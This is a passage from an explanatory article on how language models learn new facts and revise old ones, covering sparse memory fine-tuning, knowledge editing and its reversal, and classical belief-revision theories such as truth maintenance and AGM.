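2. Look up how many of 1,000 background batches, taken from ordinary pre-training text, read the same slot at least once.
3. Score each slot, giving high scores to those that the current batch reads often and the background batches rarely do.
4. Update only the values in the $t$ slots with the highest scores. The other slots still contribute to the output but don't change.

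The score is TF-IDF, which search engines use to find the words that are characteristic of a document. With $c(i)$ for the number of times the batch reads slot $i$, and $B$ for the set of background batches, it is

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B| + 1}{n_i + 1},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of background batches that read the slot. Suppose a batch makes 1,000 reads. A slot with 40 of them that appears in 5 of the 1,000 background batches scores $0.04 \times \log(1001/6)$, or about 0.20. A slot with 60 reads that appears in 900 background batches scores about 0.006. The second slot gets more use in the current batch, but the method leaves it alone because so much other text relies on it.

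Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, one after another. Each batch contained paraphrases of a single fact, and they updated 500 slots at a time, about 0.04% of the model's weights. They measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, using the F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. The score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others.

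These falls are relative to a low starting score, only about 0.14 for the ordinary model, judging by runs whose learning rate was too small to change anything. The sparse method also used plain gradient descent (SGD), while the other two used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, but the optimiser alone doesn't explain the sparse method's advantage. Lin and colleagues report that it still forgot less when all three methods used AdamW. When full fine-tuning used SGD, its best run scored 0.65 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method, and its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.01.

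The comparison with background text reduces forgetting. When the researchers ranked slots only by how often the batch read them, the model learned about as much but forgot more, and the difference grew when they updated only 50 slots. Using the TriviaQA questions themselves as the background also increased forgetting, because this did not protect slots that other subjects use.

To find where each fact was stored, the researchers then identified the slots that the model read both for the question and for every paraphrase, typically 100 to 500 of them. The model tended to read the highest-scoring slots at the same words as these shared slots, often at the end of a name. Updating only some of the shared slots was usually enough for the model to answer the question. The fact that the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin received a four-year ban had 477 shared slots, but the model could answer correctly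 after an update to 25.

### Would it correct a false belief?

Lin and colleagues added facts in this test without trying to contradict stored ones. Some of the 1,000 answers probably conflicted with a wrong guess by the model, but the researchers didn't report these cases separately or check whether any old answer survived the update. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) also examines how to add new facts to Llama 3 without harming what it already knows.

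The method might work well for Ana. Few background texts mention her, so the slots that the model reads at her name should score highly, and if they also hold her old city, the correction will change the right slots. But the 25 slots it finds that can produce "Lisbon" may not include every slot that produces "Oslo". The remaining slots could still lead the model to give the old answer when someone asks about her in an unusual way.

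The score also biases which belief gets revised. The sentence "Ana works in Lisbon" doesn't mention Norvik, so the model may not read the slots that hold the firm's address when processing it. If it does, and Norvik is a well-known company, those slots will appear in many background batches and score close to zero. Like EWC, the method protects widely used knowledge, even though outdated facts about presidents and prices are often widely used too.

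### Later tests on a smaller model

In two 2026 papers, the same four researchers at the University of Michigan added memory layers to an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained it on 60,000 four-option medical exam questions and measured forgetting with TriviaQA and with perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text. The memory works alongside the original MLP in the additive versions and replaces it in the replacement version.

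| Method | Medical questions (%) | Perplexity | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Additive memory, KL score | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Additive memory, TF-IDF score | 34.6 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| Replacement memory, KL score | 35.4 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

With additive memory, the model forgot almost nothing but also learned much less. It gained only 0.2 points with the TF-IDF score, and a model can preserve old knowledge simply by not learning anything new. When the researchers also trained the strength of the memory's contribution, the TF-IDF version gained 2.5 points but lost 1.1 points on TriviaQA. A fair comparison would stop training LoRA once it had gained the same 2.5 points and measure how much it had forgotten. Gupta and colleagues call the study a work in progress, and it covers one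 small model and one subject.

The KL score is their alternative to TF-IDF. It compares a slot's share of the reads in the current batch, $p$, with its share in the background, $q$, and equals $p\log(p/q)$ apart from small corrections. The two scores can differ sharply. For example, if the slot with 60 of 1,000 reads gets just one read in 1,000 in each of the 900 background batches where it appears, TF-IDF scores it at 0.006 because it appears in nearly every background batch. The KL score is about 0.25 because the slot's share of the background reads is tiny. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the KL rule keeps updating the same heavily read slots, which may also hold facts.

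In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), TF-IDF preserved old answers better when the model learned from TriviaQA, but a different version of the KL score did better with another set of questions, SimpleQA. This evidence is weaker because the results appear only as curves and the paper gives two different figures for the number of examples used to repair the model after the change to its layers. Neither paper tested contradictions.

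### Contradiction or a different setting

Before choosing which weights to change, a learner should check whether the new data contradicts an old belief. Suppose a model has learned that Ana works in Oslo and then reads that she works in Lisbon. She may work in Oslo in winter and in Lisbon in summer, or the new text may be a novel with a character of the same name. If the model can tell these settings apart, it can learn the new answer without giving up the old one. Clemente and colleagues suggest a similar approach for facts that change over time, which is to keep the old fact and attach a date to it instead of overwriting it. For example, "Ana worked in Oslo until March" doesn't contradict "Ana works in Lisbon".

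EWC raised this problem from the start, because it depends on detecting when one task ends and another begins. In the original experiments, an agent learned a series of Atari games. DeepMind (2017) reported that its scores rose steadily over 500 million frames, both when a "task oracle" identified the current game and when the agent inferred it using a method called forget-me-not (FMN). With FMN, the agent keeps a set of models that each predict what appears on the screen, and assumes it is playing the game whose model predicts best. It adds a new model when that would explain recent frames better than any existing one. Telling tasks apart may be harder in text, because Atari games look very different from each other, while two sentences about Ana may differ by one word.

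The same reasoning can work for text. If $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of each text $x_t$ under the old setting and a possible new one, then

$$\frac{P(\text{new} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(\text{old} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{old})}\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_t)}.$$

Suppose that the old setting gives "Lisbon" a probability of 2%, and that a new setting, which has no data yet, spreads its probability evenly over fifty cities. The first text that places Ana in Lisbon is then equally likely under both settings, so it is no evidence of a change. If the new setting gives "Lisbon" 50% after that text, each further text that places her there multiplies the odds of a new setting by 25. If the probability of a new setting starts at 1%, it is still 1% after one text, 20% after two and 86% after three. Three copies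 of the same mistaken press release would have the same effect, because the calculation treats every text as independent evidence.

Another approach takes less computation because it uses only the loss. *Task-Free Continual Learning* (Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars, 2019) treats a sudden rise in the loss as a sign that the data has changed, and updates its estimates of which weights are important once the loss has settled at a low level. This removes the need for labelled tasks. But a fact that is new and contradicts nothing can also raise the loss, as with Tomas, and a single contradicting sentence in a large batch may barely affect the average loss.

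Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, present a method that does not detect change. It estimates each weight's utility, the amount by which the loss would rise if the weight were zero, and makes smaller changes to weights with high utility. It measures utility on the incoming data and averages it over time, so protection can fade. In the chain from Ana to Norvik to Oslo, setting either link to zero would lower the loss on the new sentence from 0.5 to 0. Both links therefore have negative utility on that sentence, so it adds no protection to either. A false belief is less likely to be protected than under EWC, but the method still doesn't identify which of the two links is false.

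A trained language model may already infer the setting from its prompt. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, propose that some apparent forgetting is a wrong guess about the task. In simplified form, the model's answer is an average over the settings $s$ that the prompt might belong to:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_s p(s \mid \text{prompt})\;p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, s).$$

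Fine-tuning can change a model's answer by changing only how probable the model considers each setting. Suppose a model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 90% in the setting of some new documents and 2% everywhere else. If training raises the probability the model assigns to the new setting from 5% to 90%, the overall probability of "Lisbon" rises from 6% to 81%, even though its probability within each setting stays the same.

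To test the idea, Kotha and colleagues trained small transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. The solutions to some problems came from a fixed set, and the rest came from a continuous range. After fine-tuning on only the fixed set, the models did worse on the other problems, especially when the prompt looked as if it could have come from the fixed set. The researchers then multiplied all the answers in the prompt by a constant and divided the model's prediction by the same constant. This leaves the problem unchanged but makes the prompt look less like the fine-tuning data. It restored some of the lost performance. In language models, translating a prompt into another language brought back some abilities that fine-tuning in English had suppressed.

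Their experiments mostly concern skills, such as learning from examples, rather than single facts that new data contradicts. If the idea also applies to facts like where Ana lives, a model trained on documents about her move might answer "Lisbon" to questions in the style of those documents and "Oslo" to a question in Norwegian. That would be a good result if the documents were a novel, but if Ana had really moved, the training would have failed to correct the model's belief.

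## What remains of the old belief after an update

A model that answers "Lisbon" in English and "Oslo" in Norwegian still has the old belief about Ana, and a model that always answers "Lisbon" may have it too. The update may have removed the association with Oslo, or left it in place and added a stronger one with Lisbon. A model updated either way would pass the same tests until something weakened the new association or revived the old one.

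### Two versions in the same weights

Pham and colleagues invented biographies to create an intra-memory conflict. Of their 2,000 people, 1,000 have two conflicting biographies. Niels Cavalli, for example, studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one and at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. GPT-2 XL can't have seen these university names before, and each starts with a different token, so the token it predicts after "University of" shows which biography the prediction matches.

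The researchers applied the logit lens at three points in each layer: before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP. With $P_{\text{pre}}^l(t)$, $P_{\text{mid}}^l(t)$ and $P_{\text{post}}^l(t)$ for the probability of token $t$ at these points in layer $l$, the contributions of the two parts are

$$c_{\text{attn}}^{l}(t) = P_{\text{mid}}^{l}(t) - P_{\text{pre}}^{l}(t), \qquad c_{\text{mlp}}^{l}(t) = P_{\text{post}}^{l}(t) - P_{\text{mid}}^{l}(t).$$

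They averaged these over the 1,000 people and compared the two disputed tokens with the model's five most likely other tokens. Attention in the later layers contributed most. But the measure favours late layers, because the same increase in a token's score adds more probability once the token is already fairly likely. Adding 1 to the score raises a probability from 0.1% to 0.27%, or from 30% to 54%. The measure could therefore greatly understate an early layer's contribution.

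Patching, which replaces a layer's activation with one from another run, tests more directly whether that layer affects the answer. In one version, the researchers took the replacement from the same model as it processed a prompt about another person, who had attended the University of Ukopnwm and had only one biography. In the other, they took it from the twin model, trained without contradictions, as it processed the same prompt about Niels. They then counted how often the inserted answer became the top-ranked one.

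In GPT-2 XL, patching one attention layer from another person usually succeeded in 10% to 20% of university conflicts and 5% to 15% of employer conflicts. Patching from the twin instead raised the best rate for employers from 17% to 27% but hardly changed the rates for universities. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer. Patching its layer 33 succeeded in 70% of university conflicts when the patch came from another person and 50% when it came from the twin. The researchers did not determine why the twin did worse.

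Most patches had little effect. At layer 43 of GPT-2 XL, they typically changed the probability of an answer by less than 7.5 percentage points, and some made the inserted answer less likely. It is also unclear what information a patch inserts. An activation from a different person can't contain what the model has stored about Niels, but it can contain the name of a university that is being passed to the output. Late attention layers may select one of the two associations while both remain stored elsewhere, much as some attention heads determine whether a model answers from the prompt or from its weights when the two conflict.

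These results have limited bearing on updates, because the model learned both versions together and saw them equally often, so neither is the old one. A model that learns about Ana's move has usually seen the old version first and far more often than the new one.

### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts. A typical one was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when its temperature falls below −10 °C. They trained a LoRA correction for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting on the next. Most of the facts conflicted with general knowledge but apparently not with each other, so the twentieth fact was no reason to discard the third.

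The researchers compared two kinds of training data. Repeated statements gave the model the same sentence in two fixed formats. Varied examples gave it 24 different texts about the fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, practical consequences and contrasts with common knowledge. The test questions were new in both cases. Some asked for the fact itself, while others required the model to use it, for example to work out that a Zorvathine vessel would melt if it held liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the fact.

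Right after learning a fact from repeated statements, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient than strict grading. They could recite the fact but often couldn't use it. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. After the models had been trained on all twenty facts, strict accuracy on the first nineteen was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. A second set of facts gave similar results, 2.9% and 36.8%.

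O'Neill and colleagues tested whether varied examples store a fact more firmly. They taught the model one fact and then ten more, choosing the kind of data separately for the first fact and for the later ones. They did this three times for each of 24 first facts. The table gives the percentage of answers about the first fact that were strictly correct at the end.

| First fact learned from | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
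|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Whether the model could still use a fact depended on how it learned the ones that followed. The data for the later facts made an average difference of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). The data for the first fact made no clear difference.

Perhaps a model can fit a repeated sentence by becoming more likely to produce it whatever the question. The mistakes are consistent with this explanation. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, 68.8% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. But repeated statements also caused a larger overall change in the weights, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the difference. Repeating the experiment with weight changes of equal size would help separate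 the two explanations.

The model also forgot more after distillation than after ordinary training on varied examples. In distillation, the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. Its accuracy on the first nineteen facts was 13% when it trained on answers the copy wrote, and 27% or 31%, depending on the loss, when it wrote its own answers and learned from the copy's probabilities for each word.

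To keep the updates from interfering with each other, the researchers also penalised each new LoRA correction for responding to the same input directions as earlier ones. On a scale from 0 (no shared directions) to 1 (identical), the penalty reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small over three runs to establish a benefit. Even without the penalty, there was hardly more overlap than the value of about 0.006 expected for two random sets of 16 directions in a model of this width. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if strongly overlapping updates were made orthogonal.

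### Traces of facts the model can't use

After training on repeated statements, there were 54 cases, over three runs, in which a model failed every question about a fact. For each, O'Neill and colleagues compared the log-probability of a sentence stating the fact at three times: before the model learned it, just after, and at the end. The share of the original gain that remained is

$$s = \frac{\log p_{\text{end}} - \log p_{\text{before}}}{\log p_{\text{after}} - \log p_{\text{before}}}.$$

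The median was 0.69, so much of the gain was still there although the model could no longer answer any of the questions.

A value of 0.69 means that 69% of the gain in log-probability remained, not that the sentence was 69% as probable as just after training. If learning raised the sentence's log-probability from −40 to −10, a value of 0.69 would put it at −19.3. The sentence would then be about 11,000 times less likely than just after training, but still about a billion times more likely than at the start. Some of the remaining gain may have nothing to do with the particular fact, because training on strange sentences could make other strange sentences more likely. Measuring the log-probability of invented sentences that the model never learned would show how large this effect is.

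O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the model still stores these facts but has lost access to them, though they don't show that the facts can be recovered. General damage from training makes this explanation harder to assess. After models learned twenty facts from varied examples, their average score on a set of general tests fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. When the researchers put the learned facts back into the prompt, these models correctly answered 77.4% of questions that required using them, so they could still reason with facts they were given. But the 54 failures came from models trained on repeated statements, which may have suffered more damage.

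### Fast suppression and slow drift

Researchers who design their own language can test separately whether a model still uses something it learned and whether it still understands it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with an artificial grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model.

The grammar builds each text as a tree. In the main experiment, it starts with one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with a pair, and so on for four levels. This produces a text of 16 symbols, which is all the model receives. At each step, a symbol can become any of six pairs, which count as synonyms. No two symbols at the same level share a pair, so someone who knows the rules can work back from any text to its tree.

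Luo and colleagues trained small transformers on this language. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and continued training on texts that used only the remaining three. A British reader who sees only American English for years is in a similar position, and may stop writing "lorry" while still understanding it.

The transformers soon stopped writing the deleted pairs, whose share of the output fell from about half to nearly zero. To test understanding, the researchers replaced a permitted pair in a text with a deleted synonym and compared the model's internal vectors for the two versions. The two sets of vectors remained almost the same as each other until training had lasted orders of magnitude longer. During that time, the models could still predict the next symbol after texts containing many deleted pairs.

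The effect of the learning rate suggests that two processes are at work. With Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. If all the steps go in one direction, the weight has moved by $\eta t$ after $t$ steps, but if their directions are random, it has moved by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. To cover a distance $D$ therefore takes

$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta} \qquad \text{or} \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

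steps. If $D$ is a hundred times $\eta$, that means 100 steps or 10,000. Cutting the learning rate to a third should triple the first number and multiply the second by nine. The time it took to suppress the deleted pairs followed the first pattern, and the time it took to lose their representations followed the second. So a consistent gradient seems to change what the model writes, while accumulated noise gradually erodes what it understands.

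Two further experiments support this explanation. When Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it no longer pushed down symbols that were already unlikely, the representations decayed at the same rate. When they pulled the weights towards their pre-fine-tuning values, the models stopped writing the deleted pairs just as quickly, but a strong enough pull preserved the pairs' representations. EWC applies a similar pull, stronger for more important weights, so it too might leave an old belief largely intact even after the model's answer changes.

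The researchers found a similar pattern in a model with 34 million weights trained on mixed English and French text. When they continued training it on English alone, it largely stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only later. If they reintroduced French text before then, the model recovered its French immediately. In two larger models for writing code, they saw this delay only in some cases.

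The main experiments removed rules without adding any that contradicted them, whereas the sentence about Ana gives her a new city. In an additional test, Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level of the grammar with newly drawn ones. The models adjusted quickly at first, then needed much longer to learn the new structure. But the researchers measured only how well the models represented the new rules, so the test doesn't show whether the old ones survived.

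### Old answers that return

Suppose an engineer edits a model to say that the US president is Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden. The model gives the new answer when asked who the president is, but it may go back to the old one if the prompt first asks "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They tested it with three kinds of prompt opening: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question about the old fact. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that brought back the old answer in Llama 3 8B.

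| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated name | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Without the added openings, all three methods succeeded on every edited prompt and on 84% to 100% of paraphrases, so the usual tests would have missed the problem. But the table doesn't show how often old answers return in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only prompts that had already revived the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or a third method, MEND.

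Xie and colleagues traced the effect partly to attention heads in the later layers. Switching off the most important heads after ROME edits lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised that of the new answer from 16.5% to 20.7%. They also split each head's output matrix into directions and kept the few that contributed most to the old answer. When they read these directions through the logit lens, the old answer was among the top five words in more than 70% of cases for some heads. They conclude that the heads contain the original knowledge.

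Copying could produce the same results, because all these prompts contain the old answer. An attention head can copy "Joe Biden" from the prompt to the output without using any stored fact about who was president. Copying also fits the finding that, in the early layers, the old answer never ranked above the new one at the subject's position, where models often seem to gather facts about the subject. A simple control would put an unrelated politician's name in the same openings. If the model then named that politician as president, the prompt alone could explain much of the effect.

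### Undoing an edit

Researchers have found better evidence that old facts survive editing by restoring them without mentioning them in the prompt. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse many edits with a single mask, which sets chosen weights in an edited matrix to zero. They trained the mask on 3,000 edits to make the model prefer the old answers while zeroing few weights, then tested it on edits to other facts. In three models edited with ROME or MEMIT, the masks zeroed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one matrix, and the model preferred the old answer again for 68% to 82% of the test facts.

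Checking which of two answers the model prefers is a weak test, but the model's top answer also matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of cases. Although the training and test facts were of the same ten types, the mask was not trained on the test facts, so it is unlikely to have supplied the old answers itself. Much of the information must have survived in the other weights.

Holmov and colleagues think edits work by adding a signal so strong that attention in later layers goes to it instead of the old fact. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answers had an average probability of 0.87, whereas the old answers had averaged only 0.045 before editing. When the researchers applied the mask before editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The explanation also fits Benz and colleagues' example, in which an edited answer appeared in much earlier layers than the original answer had.

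If an edit is this strong, it should be visible in the weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used singular value decomposition, which writes the edited matrix $W'$ as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size. They then dropped the $k$ largest:

$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \tilde W = \sum_{i=k+1}^{r} \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

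Here $r$ is the rank of the matrix and $\sigma_i$ is the size of each term. A ROME edit is a rank-one matrix. If the edit is much larger than the rest of the matrix, it makes up nearly all of the first term, and dropping that term removes the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the first term pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several terms. The table gives percentages for 310 facts, each edited separately with ROME.

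| Model | Old output restored, 1 term dropped | Old output restored, 15 terms dropped | New answer remaining, 15 terms dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 93.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 78.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 62.6 | 24.5 |

The method needs no information about the edited fact and no copy of the original weights. It removes edited answers more reliably than it restores original ones. For about a fifth of the facts, for example, GPT-J ended up producing neither answer.

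Youssef and colleagues also recovered the new answer from the edited matrix. They trained other weights in the same layer on 600 edited matrices, so that the model would name the inserted answer without a prompt about the fact. On further edits of the same kinds, the model was right 88% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model and the variant of ROME. This method could help someone who suspects that a model contains planted falsehoods, but it doesn't show which weights had produced the old answer.

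Old answers survive partly because ROME changes only one layer. Someone who had saved the edit could subtract it and get the original model back. The reversal experiments therefore show that information about the old fact remains in the weights, but not that the edited model uses this information when it answers ordinary questions.

### Failed localisation or a dated record

If an old answer is easy to restore, the update may have changed the wrong weights. This is plausible for ROME, because it works in almost any layer and seems to override the old fact instead of replacing it. But a trace of the old belief doesn't prove that localisation failed, since a model could correct exactly the right belief and also keep a record of the earlier version.

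Such a record would be useful in Ana's case. If she moved in March, the model needs the old fact to answer questions about her career or to interpret an email she sent from Oslo in January. Attaching dates to facts, as Clemente and colleagues propose, would preserve it.

A dated record and a covered belief should behave differently after a move in March:

| Prompt | Old belief kept with its date | Old belief only covered |
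|---|---|---|
| Where does Ana work now? | Lisbon | Lisbon |
| Where did Ana work in January? | Oslo | Either city |
| Oslo is the capital of Norway. Where does Ana work now? | Lisbon | Sometimes Oslo |

By this standard, the traces found so far look more like leftovers than records. In Xie and colleagues' tests, models returned to the old answer because the prompt mentioned it, even though the prompt included no question about the past. O'Neill and colleagues' models confused earlier facts with unrelated later ones. Neither result rules out a dated record, because the researchers didn't ask their models what had been true before the update. Most of the edits also replaced a true statement with a false one, so there was no real change to put a date on.

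The traces of Oslo may come as much from the training data as from the choice of weights. "Ana works in Lisbon" contains no date, and a model can fit it perfectly without learning that she moved. A fairer test would train one model on only that sentence and another on varied texts, such as "Ana left Oslo for Lisbon in March", then ask both models all three questions in the table. If only the second model answered correctly, the training text would explain the traces of Oslo at least as much as which weights had changed.

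## Which other beliefs must change

A model that learns that Ana has left Norvik should also revise what it says about her colleagues and the country she works in. A system that had recorded why it held each belief could easily find these other beliefs. AI researchers built such systems in the 1970s.

### Systems that record their reasons

The best known is the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979. It works alongside a program that draws conclusions, and it stores each conclusion with a justification, which is a list of the beliefs that the conclusion came from. For Ana, the record might look like this:

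| Belief | Justification |
|---|---|
| $E$: Ana works for Norvik | Assumption |
| $L$: Norvik is in Oslo | Assumption |
| $P$: People work where their firm is | Assumption |
| $R$: The new text is reliable | Assumption |
| Ana works in Oslo | $E$, $L$, $P$ |
| Ana works in Norway | Ana works in Oslo, Oslo is in Norway |
| Ben works in Oslo | Ben works for Norvik, $L$, $P$ |
| Ana works in Lisbon | The text says so, $R$ |

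When two conclusions can't both be true, the system uses a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking:

1. Start from the conflicting conclusions, here "Ana works in Oslo" and "Ana works in Lisbon".
2. Follow their justifications back to the assumptions underneath. Treating the other facts as certain, these are $E$, $L$, $P$ and $R$.
3. Record that the four can't all be true, so that the program doesn't try the same combination again.
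4. Withdraw one of them.
5. Withdraw every conclusion that no longer has a complete justification.

If the system withdraws $E$, it stops believing that Ana works in Oslo or in Norway, but it still believes that Ben is in Oslo. If it withdraws $L$, it also stops believing that Ben is in Oslo. Simpler programs undid their most recent decision first, even if it had nothing to do with the contradiction. Doyle's system considers only the beliefs that the justifications lead to.

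Doyle's system can also reverse a withdrawal. It keeps an assumption as long as it has no reason against it. To withdraw $E$, it adds the belief "Ana has left Norvik" and justifies it by the contradiction together with $L$, $P$ and $R$. If the text later turns out to be a hoax, $R$ fails, so the justification fails too, and the system again believes that Ana works for Norvik. A trained network has no such list of justifications attached to its weights.

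But the justifications only narrow the search to four assumptions. They don't determine which one to withdraw in step 4, so the Duhem-Quine problem remains.

### The AGM theory of belief revision

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed rules for how a rational agent should change its beliefs. Their theory is known as AGM, after their initials. It represents what an agent believes as a set of sentences $K$ that contains all its own logical consequences. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, describe its three operations:

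- Expansion, $K + \varphi$, adds a sentence $\varphi$ and everything that follows from it, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, $K \div \varphi$, removes enough beliefs that $\varphi$ no longer follows.
- Revision, $K * \varphi$, adds $\varphi$ and removes whatever conflicts with it.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision through the other two:

$$K * \varphi = (K \div \lnot\varphi) + \varphi.$$

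Let $\varphi$ be "Ana works in Lisbon". The agent first stops believing that she doesn't work in Lisbon, and then adds that she does. Deleting "Ana works in Oslo" isn't enough for the first step, because that sentence still follows from $E$, $L$ and $P$. The agent must give up at least one of those three.

One of the AGM rules requires the agent to accept the new sentence, which rules out the possibility that the text is wrong. To allow for that possibility, the agent can revise by "the text says that Ana works in Lisbon" and count $R$ among its old beliefs. It can then give up $R$ instead.

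The rules don't settle which belief to give up. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) explains that they only define the range of acceptable results. An agent may drop its belief about Ana's employer or its belief about Norvik's location, because both play the same role in deriving "Ana works in Oslo". The rules even permit an agent to keep only the new sentence and its consequences, in which case a sentence about Ana would make it forget that Oslo is in Norway.

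To get a single result, the agent needs a ranking that logic doesn't supply. In one version, it ranks beliefs by how readily it would give them up, which philosophers call epistemic entrenchment. In another, it ranks possible situations by plausibility. If $[\varphi]$ is the set of situations in which $\varphi$ is true and $\preceq_K$ is the ranking, the revised beliefs are those that hold throughout

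$$[K * \varphi] = \min([\varphi], \preceq_K),$$

the most plausible situations in which Ana works in Lisbon. If a job change ranks above a move by the firm, the agent concludes that she left Norvik. If the two rank equally and above everything else, it concludes only that one or the other happened.

So the ranking determines which other beliefs must change, but Almeida and Casals note that AGM offers little guidance on where to get one. They add that, in the worst case, exact revision is too slow for large sets of beliefs.

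Aravanis describes the training of neural networks with binary inputs and outputs as a series of AGM revisions and contractions, treating a network's input-output behaviour as its beliefs. A suitable ranking of beliefs can describe a training step after the fact, but this doesn't show that the network ranked its beliefs sensibly.

### When the smallest change misses the truth

AGM is designed to change as little as possible, as Quine thought people do. Minimal revision applies this principle to the plausibility ranking. It moves the most plausible situations that fit the new information to the top and keeps the others in the same order. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) discusses a known weakness of this method, which is that an agent using it may never reach the truth, even if everything it reads is true.

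The original example has three abstract possibilities, which here become places where Ana may work: only Oslo, only Lisbon, or both. Each text mentions one city where she works, and no text mentions a city where she doesn't. The agent initially ranks "only Oslo" as the most plausible, followed by "only Lisbon" and then "both". Suppose she works in both. The table compares minimal revision with conditioning, which discards every possibility that a text contradicts.

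| City in the text | Belief under minimal revision | Belief under conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Only Oslo | Only Oslo |
| Lisbon | Only Lisbon | Only Lisbon |
| Oslo | Only Oslo | Both |
| Lisbon | Only Lisbon | Both |

Under minimal revision, the agent switches back and forth forever because "both" never rises above the other two. A different starting order doesn't help, because if "both" starts at least as high as "only Oslo", the agent can never settle on "only Oslo" when that is the truth.

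A language model trained on one document after another could get stuck in a similar way if each update makes only the smallest change needed to fit the latest document.

Baccini and colleagues show that minimal revision succeeds in some broad classes of problem, such as those with finitely many possibilities and data that also include negative facts like "Ana doesn't work in Oslo". It still needs the right starting order, and some of their results fail when some of the observations are false. With conditioning, a single false observation can permanently eliminate the truth.

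### A Bayesian calculation

A Bayesian agent avoids permanent mistakes of this kind by giving every possibility a probability. The earlier calculation for Ana treated each possible error as equally likely to produce the sentence about Lisbon. A more realistic calculation uses a separate probability of "Lisbon" for each explanation. The table uses invented numbers and ignores remote work. It assumes that at most one of the three events happened, and that a text would have given Oslo if none of them had happened.

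| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability of "Lisbon" if true | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana changed jobs | 10% | 2% | 0.0020 | 69% |
| Norvik moved | 1% | 5% | 0.0005 | 17% |
| The report is false | 2% | 2% | 0.0004 | 14% |

Each explanation's posterior is its product divided by the sum of all the products, which is 0.0029. These posteriors depend on background knowledge. If Norvik already had a large office in Lisbon, and half of its possible moves were therefore to that city, a move by the firm would become the most likely explanation, at 68%.

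The posteriors also determine how far related beliefs should shift. Suppose that, according to a second text, Ben, who works for Norvik, is in Lisbon. Suppose also that such a text has a probability of 98% if the firm moved there and 0.3% otherwise.

| Belief | Before either text | After the text about Ana | After the text about Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana works in Lisbon | 0.25% | 86% | Over 99% |
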